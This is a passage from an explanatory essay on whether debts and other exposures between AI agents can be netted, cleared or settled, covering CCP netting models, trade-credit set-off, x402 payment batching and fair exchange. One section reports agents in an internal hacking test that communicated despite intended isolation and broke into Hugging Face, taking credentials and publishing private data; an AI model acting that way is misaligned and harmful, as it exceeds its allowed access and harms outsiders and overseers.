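If C has $9 of outside money and the others have none, we can find the clearing vector for the four agents by first assuming that everyone pays in full. A would receive $80 but owes $100, and C would have $99 but owes $110, so both default. C therefore pays 90 cents on the dollar, which is $72 to A and $27 to D. A passes its $72 to B. D pays B the full $20 and keeps $7. B has now received $92, so it can pay C the full $90, as assumed, and keep $2. The clearing vector is $72 for A, $90 for B, $99 for C and $20 for D.

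B ends up with $2 instead of $30. Of the $28 it loses, $20 is A's shortfall. B loses the other $8 because C, which owed B nothing, didn't have the $20 it needed.

A failed agent may also have creditors outside the group. Suppose A owes outsiders $300, and its only asset is the $80 that C owes it. Without netting, B receives a quarter of the $80 and loses $80 of the $100 it is owed. If the group netted its debts before A failed, B loses only $20, but the outsiders get nothing instead of $60. A's creditors lose $320 in total either way. Because netting moves $60 of the loss from B to the outsiders, A's liquidator would have a good reason to challenge it. The hub's rules therefore have to be enforceable under insolvency law, which is difficult to ensure when members are spread over many countries.

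### Clearing only one kind of contract

So far the agents have had only one kind of claim on one another. Derivatives dealers have several, and two dealers can usually net all their contracts with each other. If one kind of contract moves to a CCP, the two dealers can no longer net it against the rest. Suppose dealer P owes dealer Q $100 million on credit default swaps (a form of insurance against a borrower's default), and Q owes P $150 million on interest rate swaps. With bilateral netting, P can lose at most $50 million if Q fails. If a CCP takes over the credit default swaps, P can lose the whole $150 million.

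This example comes from *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009; final version 2011). Duffie and Zhu asked when the gain from netting many dealers' positions in one class of contract outweighs the loss of netting between pairs of dealers across classes. Their model has N dealers, each trading K classes of contract with every other dealer. The amount one dealer owes another in each class is random and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is independent of all the others. A negative amount means that the second dealer owes the first.

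A dealer loses money in a default only if the failed dealer owed it something, so its exposure is the amount owed to it when that amount is positive, and zero otherwise. If the amount is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected exposure is σ/√(2π). The sum of m independent amounts of this kind has standard deviation σ√m, so the expected exposure on the sum is σ√(m/(2π)).

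Without a CCP, a dealer nets all K classes with each of N − 1 others, and its total expected exposure is

(N − 1) × σ√(K/2π).

If a CCP clears one class, the dealer nets the other K − 1 classes bilaterally. It also has a single exposure to the CCP, made up of N − 1 amounts. Its total is now

(N − 1) × σ√((K − 1)/2π) + σ√((N − 1)/2π).

Clearing helps if this total is smaller. Removing the common factor σ/√(2π) and dividing by N − 1 gives

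√K − √(K − 1) > 1/√(N − 1).

The difference between the two roots on the left, multiplied by their sum, equals 1. The condition is therefore the same as √K + √(K − 1) < √(N − 1). At the break-even point the roots add up to √(N − 1) and differ by 1/√(N − 1), so √K is half the total of those two quantities. Squaring it gives the result: clearing one class lowers expected exposure only if

K < N² / (4(N − 1)).

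Four classes require at least 15 dealers, because 225/56 is about 4.02, whereas 14 dealers give 196/52, or about 3.77. For K classes, where K is at least two, the minimum is 4K − 1 dealers, so each additional class raises it by four. A CCP that clears every class always reduces exposure in this model. Duffie and Zhu also found that if one CCP for a class is worthwhile, adding a second for the same class never reduces exposure further, because it divides the positions available for netting.

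Cont and Kokholm (2013), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, objected that the result depends heavily on assuming that all classes of derivatives are equally risky and independent. Using the market values of six classes in June 2010, they calculated how many members a CCP for credit default swaps would need. Under equal risk per dollar and independence, it would need 461, far more than any such CCP could expect. When they made credit default swaps three times as risky per dollar as the other classes, the number fell to 54. Adding a correlation of 10% between classes reduced it to 17. Riskier contracts leave more exposure for the CCP to net. Correlation makes bilateral netting less useful because a dealer that is owed money on one class tends to be owed money on the others too.

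They then simulated 20 dealers, half of them based on the positions of large US dealers in 2009. With independent, normally distributed exposures, clearing only interest rate swaps cut total expected exposure by 26%. Clearing only credit default swaps raised it by 2%, but clearing both cut it by 36% with separate CCPs and by 44% with a joint one. These results are a good answer to the claim that clearing usually increases exposure, although the underlying trade-off remains.

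Both models assume that every dealer trades with every other. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015), in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?*, let the number of trading partners, S, vary from dealer to dealer. The condition becomes

√K + √(K − 1) < E[S] / E[√S]

where E stands for the average over dealers. If everyone has N − 1 partners, the right-hand side is √(N − 1), as in Duffie and Zhu's model. In a scale-free network, a few dealers have a great many partners and most have very few. For the version that Garratt and Zimmerman analysed, the right-hand side approaches only 2.17 as the network grows, while two classes already require more than 2.41. Clearing one class out of several therefore raises expected exposure however many dealers join. It does make exposure less variable in large networks, which a cautious dealer might prefer.

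Another model uses core-periphery networks, in which a well-connected core trades with a sparsely connected periphery. With settings chosen to resemble real markets, clearing one of two classes reduced average exposure only in networks of more than 93 members. None of these models accounts for a CCP being safer than an ordinary dealer, so they understate the case for clearing if the CCP is sound.

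For agents, the classes would be different kinds of claim between the same two deployers, such as invoices, refunds and prepaid credit. Suppose A owes B $100 for a study, and B owes A an $80 refund for an earlier one. If B fails, A can generally deduct the refund and pay $20. But if the hub has taken over the invoice and not the refund, A has to pay the hub $100 and claim the $80 from B. The hub has then increased A's exposure to B from nothing to $80. It could avoid this by netting refunds as well as invoices, but it would have to price unfinished work before including it.

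Agents whose deployers deal with each other only once would lose nothing in this way, since they have no other claims to net. The danger is greatest for deployers with a long-standing relationship, who are also most likely to give each other credit.

### Setting off trade debts

Ordinary companies can cancel cycles of debt without a CCP. Slovenia has long had a national scheme in which firms report their debts to a public agency, AJPES, which looks for cycles and reduces every debt in a cycle by the same amount. Fleischman, Dini and Littera (2020) studied combining this kind of set-off with mutual credit, in which members pay one another by running up limited debts to the network.

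Set-off alone would clear $270 of the four agents' $320 in debts, or 84%, but that example was built around cycles. A real economy also has chains of debt that start with a consumer and end with a worker or a tax office, and those debts don't cancel.

Set-off requires no guarantor because each member gives up a claim and a debt of the same size. Nobody pays cash, so the agency that calculates the set-off can't lose any. But the original debtors still owe the remaining $50, and if A then fails, B still loses $20.

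A proposed system called Cycles would do this without a central agency. *Cycles Protocol* (2025) describes peer-to-peer trade-credit set-off that uses encryption and clears debts in batches. According to *Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026), the set-off is atomic, meaning that either every cancellation in a cycle takes effect or none does. Set-off extinguishes debts, whereas novation by a CCP transfers the risk of default to somebody else.

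Cycles records existing debts as well as commitments about the future, which its designers call acceptances. Its software can then look for clearing paths that existing debts alone don't form. For example, a lender might be willing to pay B the remaining $20 that A owes and accept A's promise to repay it. B would then have its money, and the risk that A fails would pass from B to the lender.

A program could easily take part in either kind of scheme, but only if it had debts, which means some seller must have delivered before being paid.

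### Batching x402 payments

Payments between agents are often so small that the cost of making them matters more than the risk of default. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes two ways of settling them. Either each payment goes directly onto the blockchain, or the agents exchange signed updates and settle the total later in a single transaction.

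x402 added a scheme for settling totals in May 2026. Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, present it as a way to charge per request, or even per word of a model's output, without paying a blockchain fee each time. The technical steps are in x402's *Batch Settlement*, whose sample code sells weather data for up to one cent a request.

Suppose A wants that data from B. A first deposits money in an escrow contract on the blockchain. By default the deposit is five times the maximum price, which here comes to five cents. This opens a payment channel that runs only from A to B. With its first request A sends a signed voucher that entitles B to one cent. The next voucher is for two cents and the one after that for three. Vouchers are cumulative, so B needs only the latest. B checks the signature and sends the data without waiting for the blockchain.

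Later B claims three cents and whatever other buyers owe it in one transaction, and a separate transaction sends the money to its wallet. If A makes no more requests, it can get the remaining two cents back. A can also withdraw without B's cooperation, but only after a delay (one day in the sample code), and B has to claim before the delay ends.

Whiteside and colleagues call the voucher a cumulative "I owe you", but A has already put up the money, so it isn't credit in the ordinary sense. If A's deployer goes bankrupt, B can still claim its three cents from the escrow contract. B's main risk is forgetting to claim in time or losing the voucher.

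Batching adds up payments that go in the same direction, while netting subtracts payments that go in opposite directions. Suppose A makes 1,000 one-cent calls to B in a day, and B makes 900 to A. They need two channels because each channel runs only one way, and each agent has to deposit enough to cover its own purchases, whatever the other owes it. Batching replaces the 1,900 small transfers with a few larger ones, but A still pays B $10 and B still pays A $9. Netting would leave one payment of $1 from A to B.

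Gateway, Circle's service for combining small payments, comes closer to multilateral netting. According to Circle's *How batched settlement works*, Gateway calculates the net change in every participant's balance and applies all the changes in one blockchain transaction. Circle says the smallest practical payment is about one cent when payments settle separately and a millionth of a dollar when they settle in a batch. If the four agents settled their invoices in a single Gateway batch, their balances would change by the net positions in the table.

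The four agents would still need deposits of $320. Gateway locks a buyer's money as soon as the seller submits the authorisation, and the seller can't spend it until the batch has settled. So A would need $100 in its account, B $90, C $110 and D $20, even though the net changes come to only $40. Gateway's netting saves transfers and fees, but it can't reduce the sellers' exposure to the buyers because the deposits already cover it.

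Most x402 purchases leave hardly any debt to net or novate, because the buyer has already paid. The buyer may still be waiting for data or work, but netting payments does not help ensure that it arrives.

### Chains and cycles among agents

Even if agents did give each other credit, netting would save little unless their debts formed cycles. The debts in the original market study formed no cycle, since A owed B $100, and B owed $30 to C and $20 to D. The net positions are −$100, +$50, +$30 and +$20, so a hub could settle $150 of debts with $100. The $50 saved is the money B would have received from A and passed on to C and D. Set-off of the Slovenian kind would cancel none of these debts because it needs a cycle.

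Netting this chain would help B, which could pay its suppliers without first raising $50. Without a guarantee, however, it would leave C and D worse off. B owed them their money whether or not A paid, but once the hub has netted the debts, A is the only agent paying in, and if A fails, C and D get nothing from the hub. They would have exchanged a claim on B, a customer they chose, for one that depends on A, a company they may never have heard of. The hub could prevent this by guaranteeing the payments, but it could then lose the full $100.

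The x402 payments recorded so far resemble the market study more than the table of cycles. Ling and colleagues mapped payments on Base as a network of about 537,000 wallets and 719,000 links from payer to recipient. The network's reciprocity was 0.025, on a scale where 1 means every link has another in the opposite direction and a value near 0 means return links are no more common than chance would produce. Nearly all links ran from a group of wallets that paid to a group that received, and there was hardly any core of wallets connected by payments in both directions. A fifth of all payments went to recipients that never paid anyone.

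The network consisted mostly of separate stars, each with many payers around one recipient, and the largest 20 stars accounted for 93% of payments. The pattern was similar on Solana, another blockchain, where 95% of payers sent at least 90% of their payments to a single recipient.

A star network is poorly suited to clearing one kind of claim. In Garratt and Zimmerman's condition, the right-hand side stays below 2 for a single star of any size, which is less than the 2.41 required for two classes. Their model also overstates how much agents can net, because it assumes that a debt is equally likely to run in either direction, while a wallet that only buys from one seller has nothing to net.

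Some money on Base did travel in circles. The operator of a service called lnpay funded a set of wallets, which paid $415,765 to its hub, and the hub sent 98% of that back to the original funder. But these circles include the operator's own funding transfers, so they aren't cycles of debt between independent traders. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports something similar in a smaller set of x402 payments. It concludes that neither of the two months it compares had genuine economic activity. By its account, the $108,700 that moved in December 2025 was money cycling back to its source, and the 240,098 payments in March 2026 were machine calls, typically for a fraction of a cent, worth $326 in total. A company that controls the wallets on both sides can net the payments in its own accounts, so it doesn't need a hub.

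Other measurements don't settle whether cycles exist. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found a broad range of sellers relative to buyers in 11.64 million payments over 30 days, but a count of sellers doesn't show whether they also buy from their customers. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed 66.1 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains. They treated any wallet that both bought and sold as two separate participants, which is sensible for rating sellers but means their analysis can't detect cycles.

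Their figures show there would be little money to net. Over 157 days, 162,882 buyers spent $6.1 million, or about $37 each. If every purchase had been made on credit and every debt had been part of a cycle that cancelled out completely, netting would have reduced the average buyer's payments by about 24 cents a day.

The shape of the network doesn't prove that the trade is artificial. Ling and colleagues point out that honest customers paying for a metered service would produce the same stars. A city's electricity payments would look similar, and people don't generally expect the power company to net them against what it buys from its customers. Cycles are more likely among agents that sell specialised work to one another and invoice for it monthly. If a significant number of such agents exist, x402's records would include their payments but not the invoices that a hub could have netted beforehand.

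## Exposures that cannot be netted

The four agents could net their invoices because each invoice was for money that one agent owed another. But agents can also lose things that never appear on an invoice, such as a trade secret or control of an account. A hub could net those losses only if they met the conditions for set-off, the cancelling of two debts against each other.

### What set-off requires

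The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (UNIDROIT, 2016), model rules from an intergovernmental organisation that works on private law, allow set-off only if the two parties owe each other money or other performances of the same kind. The party setting off must already be entitled to perform its own side. The other party's debt must be due, and its existence and amount must be certain.

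English insolvency law is less strict about amounts. When a company goes into liquidation, *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* require an account of what the company and each creditor owe each other from their mutual dealings, and only the balance is payable. A debt counts even if it falls due later, depends on an event that may never happen, or must be estimated "as a matter of opinion". The UK Insolvency Service's *Right of set-off* adds that the parties can't agree to exclude these rules. Without them, a creditor would have to pay its own debt in full and might recover only a fraction of what the failed company owed it.

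Both sets of rules require mutual claims, meaning claims that the same two parties have against each other. If A owes B $100 and B owes C $100, A can't set anything off, because it has no claim on B. Airlines ran into this problem when they netted their debts through a clearing house that wasn't a party to them. After the airline British Eagle failed, the House of Lords ruled in 1975 that its liquidator could collect directly from Air France. A hub that has novated the debts avoids the problem, because each member then has claims and debts only with the hub.

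The English rules also exclude a claim that a creditor bought knowing that a winding-up petition was pending. Otherwise A, which owes B $100, could wait until B was failing, buy $100 of other agents' claims on B for a few dollars, and use them to cancel its own debt. Software agents could find and buy such claims very quickly, so a hub would need a similar rule.

Set-off therefore needs mutual claims, a common unit, and amounts that are fixed or that someone can value. The claims must also run in opposite directions. If B owes A $30 and another $20, A can't use one debt to cancel the other. This is obvious with only two debts, but easier to overlook when hundreds of agents fail at once.

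### Half-finished work

Some work has a natural unit. If D owes B ten hours of computing and B owes D six hours on the same type of processor, set-off leaves D owing four hours. The hours may not have to be identical. According to UNIDROIT's official commentary, two obligations to deliver wine from the same vineyard but from different years may be of the same kind, and whether they are can depend on trade practice.

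B's market study has no such unit. Suppose A owes B a product design in return for the study, and each agent has done half of its job. Half a study doesn't cancel half a design, because they are different things. The commentary also rules out set-off when one of the obligations is personal, though a court might not regard an AI agent's work as personal in this sense.

Valuing the obligations in money gives them a common unit, but deciding which price to use is harder than the netting itself. Suppose agent A agreed to pay agent B $100 on delivery of a study, and B becomes insolvent with the study half written. Another agent offers to finish it for $130, so B's failure costs A $30. If A still owes B $50 for an earlier job, English insolvency law would let A deduct the $30 and pay B's liquidator $20. But if the liquidator finds an agent who would finish the study for $110, A's loss is only $10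 and it has to pay $40.

If B hasn't failed but the two sides disagree, UNIDROIT's rules are stricter. A can deduct an unproven claim from what it owes under the same contract, for instance by withholding part of the price of a defective study, but it can't deduct the claim from its debt for the earlier job until the amount is certain. A hub that netted disputed claims across many contracts would need its members to accept broader rules than these, and it would need someone to settle the disputes.

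### Leaked data and delegated authority

Suppose A gives B the manufacturer's product plans, B gives A some unpublished research, and each leaks what it received, costing the other's deployer $1,000. A hub could cancel the deployers' equal claims for damages, but the plans and the research would still be public. Each deployer would have lost $1,000 and would no longer have a claim to compensation.

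Unlike the net positions on the agents' invoices, these losses don't add up to zero. The two deployers are $2,000 worse off between them, and rearranging their claims doesn't change that. The $1,000 figure is also optimistic, because a competitor that has read the product plans is unlikely to admit it, and the manufacturer may never find out how many sales it lost.

Holding each other's secrets can still be useful to both sides. If B knows that A could retaliate, it has a reason not to leak A's plans deliberately. But this deterrence doesn't work against a thief who steals both sets of secrets or a software defect that makes B publish secrets by accident.

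Credentials create a similar exposure. A credential is a password or digital token that lets its holder act for someone else. If A gives B a credential to spend up to $500, A can lose that much even though B owes it nothing. If B gives A a similar credential, B can lose $500 too, and A's risk is as large as before. Until B misspends some of the money, the $500 is only the most A could lose. After that, A has an ordinary claim for a known sum, which a hub could net.

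A credential that lets B edit the manufacturer's database doesn't even have that limit. The loss depends on what B, or anyone who steals the credential, does with it. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Trust* that clients often have to give an agent access to money, code or data before they can verify its work. The agent might then corrupt the data, disclose it or commit the client to something irreversible, so the total loss is hard to bound in advance.

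A client can also lose money when everybody has behaved properly. *RAILS*, a proposal by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), gives the example of an agent with valid authority that makes a valid payment to an honest merchant. The merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the agent ordered the wrong thing. If the client runs the agent itself, the client may have nobody to claim from, and a hub can't net a loss that isn't a claim on anyone.

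### Damage that spreads or can't be undone

Errors in data and code can reach people who never dealt with the supplier. Suppose C sells B data for $30, and the data contain a mistake. B uses them in studies for ten clients, and each client loses $200 by acting on its study. If the contracts make every supplier fully liable, the clients have claims of $2,000 on B, and B has a claim of $2,000 on C.

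A hub could take B out of the middle, as it shortened the chain of debts in the original market study. C would then owe the clients $2,000, and it might have little more than the $30 it earned. Netting can't reduce that debt because all the claims are against C, which has none to offset them. If C's contract limits its liability to the price of the data, B can recover only $30 and must bear the other $1,970.

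The amount may also keep growing, because the clients can pass on the wrong figures before anyone notices. Code carries the same risk. Hua and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose subtle error in a live system causes outages, corrupted data and expensive recovery work. Before a hub could value the claims, someone would have to find every affected copy and work out which losses the error caused.

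Some irreversible actions are much easier to price than others. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan mention an AI travel agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. If the flights cost $600 and nobody can use them, the traveller has lost about $600, which a hub could net as a debt. In another of their examples, an AI legal agent drafts a supply contract that gives up an indemnity (a promise by the other side to cover certain losses), and the client notices only after signing. The client may lose nothing, or it may lose its business if the event the indemnity covered occurs.

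In the system de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, a settlement stays provisional until the evidence is strong enough, the verifiers have resolved their disagreements and the time for appeals has passed. Until then the system can reverse the payment, but not the signature on the supply contract. They call this process clearing, but it mainly determines whether an agent did what it promised and who is responsible if it didn't. A hub would need such decisions before it could net any disputed claim.

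### Harm to outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were undergoing an internal test of their hacking abilities when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and some credentials, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

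Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it owed nothing from the test that could be set against its loss. If the agents had been trading with one another through a hub, the hub could have netted all their debts to zero, but Hugging Face's loss would have been the same.

An outsider harmed by agents may still have a legal claim for damages against whoever is responsible for them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability. But there is no opposing claim to net against the outsider's, and the outsider never agreed to a hub's rules on how much it may recover. Netting can also leave outsiders worse off, as it did when the group cancelled its debts before A failed and A's other creditors received nothing.

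### When every loss has the same sign

When the price of sugar fell, the CCP could pay Y's gain out of what X and Z had lost. But if a hundred agents share a defective language model and all deliver bad work on the same day, their clients lose money and nobody gains a matching amount.

This is common failure, the failure of many agents at once from one cause. Suppose that a hub has promised to pay $100 for each failed job, and that each of 100 jobs has a 5% chance of failing. The hub expects to lose $500 on average. How far the actual loss strays from $500 depends on whether the jobs fail together. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one job, n is the number of jobs, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

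σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

Here σ is about $21.80. If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the total is $218. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about $720. If all the jobs succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is $2,179. In that case the hub loses $10,000 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise.

Independent failures don't cancel one another either, but their total is predictable across many jobs, so the hub can cover it with a fee, as an insurer does. Correlated failures make the total much less predictable, and recruiting more agents helps little. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation per job is $7.20 for 100 jobs and stays above $6.89 however many jobs the hub adds.

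Different models make many of the same mistakes, so running agents on different models is only a partial remedy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, averaged across all pairs of models, compared with 13% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the second, the average was 60%, compared with 33%.

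Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and, where it was known, architecture. If a hub required its members to use several suppliers, their errors would be somewhat more independent, but the gain might be smaller than expected if everyone chose the best model from each supplier.

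The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and when an answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on a right answer that is marked wrong. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same answer, which could be due to a shared error or a faulty question.

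Forecasting avoids the problem of faulty answer keys because forecasts are scored against actual events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the correlation. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from earlier research that didn't use the same questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

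None of these studies measured how often agents fail together at paid work, so it would be a mistake to put 0.77 into the formula for the hub. But a much lower correlation would still be dangerous, because even 0.1 more than tripled the standard deviation of the hub's losses.

Shared errors can also prevent a loss from becoming a claim. Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the answers of others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. If the evaluator of B's study runs on a model that makes B's mistakes, it may approve the study, leaving the manufacturer with a loss that no hub has recorded.

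### Can a price make anything nettable?

One might object that these exposures only need to be priced. Once the parties agree on what a leak or a late study costs, one owes the other a sum of money, which a hub can net like any other debt. English insolvency law largely supports this view, since it accepts amounts that are a matter of opinion.

Many commercial contracts include a liquidated damages clause, which fixes in advance the sum that one party will owe the other for a particular breach. Suppose that A owes B $100 for a study, and B must pay A $50 for every hour it is late. If the study is one hour late, B owes $50, so A pays B the remaining $50. If it is three hours late, B owes $150 and pays A $50. A hub could calculate the net payment from the time of delivery, but it would still need a rule to stop B from avoiding damages by delivering a blank page on time.

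The clause fixes what B owes, which may have little relation to what the manufacturer loses. Suppose the three-hour delay costs the manufacturer a $5,000 contract. The manufacturer is owed $150 under the clause and bears the other $4,850 itself. It can't solve this by setting an enormous hourly rate, because English and American courts can refuse to enforce a sum that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects. B may also have only $40 in its wallet, which wouldn't cover even the $150.

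Hua and colleagues' proposal would leave a similar gap. An underwriter would pay a client's loss up to the policy limit, and the client would bear the rest. Their model covers only monetary assets. They describe extending it to other assets as straightforward but highly dependent on context, which seems to concede most of the difficulty. They also treat tax filing as a job in which the client can lose only the fee, although elsewhere they mention penalties and audits among the consequences of a wrong return.

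A and B could write a figure such as $10,000 into their contract as the damages for leaked secrets. This would create a debt that a hub could net, but there is no accepted way to measure the loss, so the figure would be a guess. If it was too low, the victim would bear the difference. For harm to somebody who hasn't signed the contract, A and B can agree which of them will pay, but not how much that person may claim.

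As the objection says, a price gives a failure a unit and an amount, so late delivery and much unfinished work can be netted. But netting also requires a claim in the opposite direction, which a price doesn't create. If a hundred agents with the same defect each owe $50 for lateness, the hub has $5,000 to collect for their clients and nothing to set against it. Somebody could agree in advance to pay when the model fails, but that would be insurance, whether provided by an underwriter or by a pool funded by every member.

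In the table, "nettable after pricing" means that a hub can net the agreed or estimated sum, but the victim bears any loss above that sum.

| Exposure | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted invoices and refunds that are due | Nettable | Both sides owe fixed sums of money |
| Standard computing hours owed in both directions | Nettable | The hours are of the same kind |
| Late delivery at an agreed hourly rate | Nettable after pricing | The contract turns each hour into a debt |
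| Unfinished bespoke work | Nettable after pricing | The cost of finishing it gives an estimate, though quotes may differ |
| Money misspent under a credential with a spending limit | Nettable after pricing | The loss is a known sum once it has happened |
| Irreversible purchases with a market price, such as unusable flights | Nettable after pricing | The price gives a fair estimate of the loss |
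| Irreversible actions with open-ended consequences | Not nettable | Nobody can value the loss until much later |
| Leaked data | Not nettable | Claims for damages may cancel, but both secrets stay public |
| Credentials that give control of systems or records | Not nettable | The possible loss has no clear limit, and a credential in return doesn't reduce it |
| Corrupted code or records passed downstream | Not nettable | The claims all lead back to one source |
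| Harm to outsiders | Not nettable | The outsider has no debt to the group that could offset its loss |
| Common failure | Not nettable | The losses add up and nobody has a matching gain |

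## Exchanging work and payment at the same moment

Netting reduces what agents owe one another, but it doesn't protect a buyer who has paid for work that never arrives. One way to protect both sides is to exchange work and payment at the same moment, so that neither has to go first. Financial markets have done this for decades with securities and currencies, but it is harder with a data file or a market study.

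### Delivery versus payment

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trading. The banking day was over in Germany, but it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks and were waiting to receive dollars in New York. After the closure, Herstatt's New York bank stopped paying out Herstatt's dollars. A bank that had paid 25 million marks for $10 million did not receive the dollars, and had to claim in the bankruptcy like any other creditor.

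Currency traders still call this Herstatt risk. Markets in shares and bonds remove it with delivery versus payment, in which a security changes hands only if the payment does too. The equivalent for currencies is payment versus payment, which CLS Bank has offered since 2002 by settling both sides of a trade together.

Suppose X is due to pay Y $250,000 today for 500 tonnes of sugar, with no CCP between them. If X pays first and Y then fails, X can lose the whole $250,000. Under delivery versus payment, X keeps its money but still has no sugar. If the market price has risen to $520 a tonne, X has to pay somebody else $260,000 for the same amount, $10,000 more than it agreed with Y. Margin exists to cover this smaller loss. When X failed in the earlier example, finding a new buyer for its 300 tonnes cost the CCP $6,000, although the sugar was worth about $150,000.

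The same is true of agents. If A pays for its market study only on delivery, it can't lose the $100 when B fails. But A still has to pay any extra that a substitute charges, and may miss Friday's deadline. A buyer whose ten-cent company lookup fails can usually try another seller and lose almost nothing.

A securities depository can offer delivery versus payment because it controls the record of who owns each security, so it can hold back the transfer until the buyer has paid. Nobody keeps such a record for market studies. Once A has the file, A can read and copy it, and B can't take it back.

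### The fair-exchange problem

Computer scientists call the general version of this problem fair exchange. Two parties who don't trust each other want to swap digital items, such as a payment and a file. The swap must go through if both act honestly. If one cheats or disappears, the other must be able to stop waiting, and the cheater must not end up with both items.

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two anonymous people who want to reveal their identities to each other by swapping signed digital identity cards. Whoever sends a card first may get nothing back. A third party they both trust can solve this by collecting both cards and then forwarding them.

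Pagnia and Gärtner showed in 1999 that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without such a third party. In simplified terms, neither side starts with what it needs to obtain the other's item, and both have it by the end. Each message tells only its recipient something new, so one side must have what it needs before the other does, and it can then stop replying. More messages or better encryption only change when this happens. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) similarly proved that, in networks where messages arrive within a known time, fair exchange has no solution unless the participants can identify a process that all of them trust in advance.

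A and B could reduce the risk by splitting the job. If B sends ten chapters and A pays $10 for each, neither can cheat the other out of more than about $10. Splitting works well for weather readings, because each is useful alone, but badly for a study whose conclusions are in the last chapter. If B never sends that chapter, A may have paid $90 for nine chapters it can't use.

The trusted party only has to step in when an exchange goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for swapping digital signatures that represent something of value, such as an electronic cheque or an airline ticket. Roughly, the two sides first swap sealed versions of their signatures, which the recipient can check but only the trusted party can open. They then swap the signatures themselves. If one side cheats or crashes, the other takes the sealed version to the trusted party. Either side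 can force the exchange to a fair end within a reasonable time, without the other's cooperation.

An optimistic protocol would suit a hub, which could serve many agents with little work if it had to act only in disputes. But the third party in such a protocol can complete the exchange only because the missing item already exists in sealed form and a signature can be tested mathematically. The third party couldn't complete the exchange if B hadn't written the study, and it would have to read a sealed study to find out whether it was worthless.

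### Where an x402 purchase can fail

Suppose that B buys C's data for $30 through x402. The purchase typically goes as follows, in a shortened version of the sequence that Li, Wang and colleagues describe in *A402* (2026):

1. B asks C's server for the data.
2. The server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price and where to pay.
3. B signs an authorisation for $30 and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
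4. The server asks a facilitator to check the signature and B's balance.
5. C prepares the data.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle, and the facilitator sends the transfer to the blockchain.
7. The blockchain confirms the transfer, and the facilitator tells C.
8. C sends B the data.

C risks doing the work at step 5 without being paid. The check at step 4 shows that B had the money at that moment, but it doesn't set the money aside, so the transfer may still fail. B risks paying for nothing between steps 7 and 8, when C has the $30 and B doesn't yet have the data. C's server might crash at that point, or C might keep the money without sending the data.

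Sellers can change the order. Fireblocks, a company that provides its own facilitator, documents a version in which the server verifies the payment and settles it before returning anything. Other sellers hand over the resource before the payment is final. Each order puts the risk in a different place:

| Order after the signature check | What the seller can lose | What the buyer can lose |
|---|---|---|
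| Work, send, settle | The work and control of the result | Little |
| Work, settle, send | The work | The payment |
| Settle, work, send | Little | The payment |

x402 deliberately leaves a gap between checking a payment and settling it. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), this gap lets x402 handle many requests quickly but also causes several kinds of error. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) shows that outsiders can exploit the gap too. In one attack, the seller grants access before the payment is final. In another, somebody uses up a valid authorisation and the buyer gets no service. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) derived eight security rules for facilitators and found that deployed systems often broke them. Better software could fix many of these faults, but either the buyer would still have to pay before receiving the service or the seller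 would have to provide it before being paid.

Pricing by use adds another risk, which is that the seller may overstate the use. Coinbase says a buyer can authorise a maximum payment and the seller can then settle only for what the buyer used. If B authorises $30 and C reports $28 of use, B needs a way to check C's meter.

These risks are tolerable for most x402 purchases, because the typical payment is ten cents or less and a cheated buyer can go elsewhere. They matter more when the price is $30, or when an agent makes thousands of calls before anyone looks at the results.

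### How A402 ties the payment to the result

Li and colleagues propose a system, also called A402, in which the seller can't collect the payment without releasing the result. It combines a payment channel, an unusual kind of digital signature and trusted hardware, which is a protected part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents.

Before any purchase, C registers a fingerprint of the program that will answer requests, along with a certificate showing that the program runs inside genuine trusted hardware. B deposits money in a channel on the blockchain. A program called the vault, which also runs in trusted hardware, manages the channel for B and passes messages between B and C. The $30 purchase then takes four steps.

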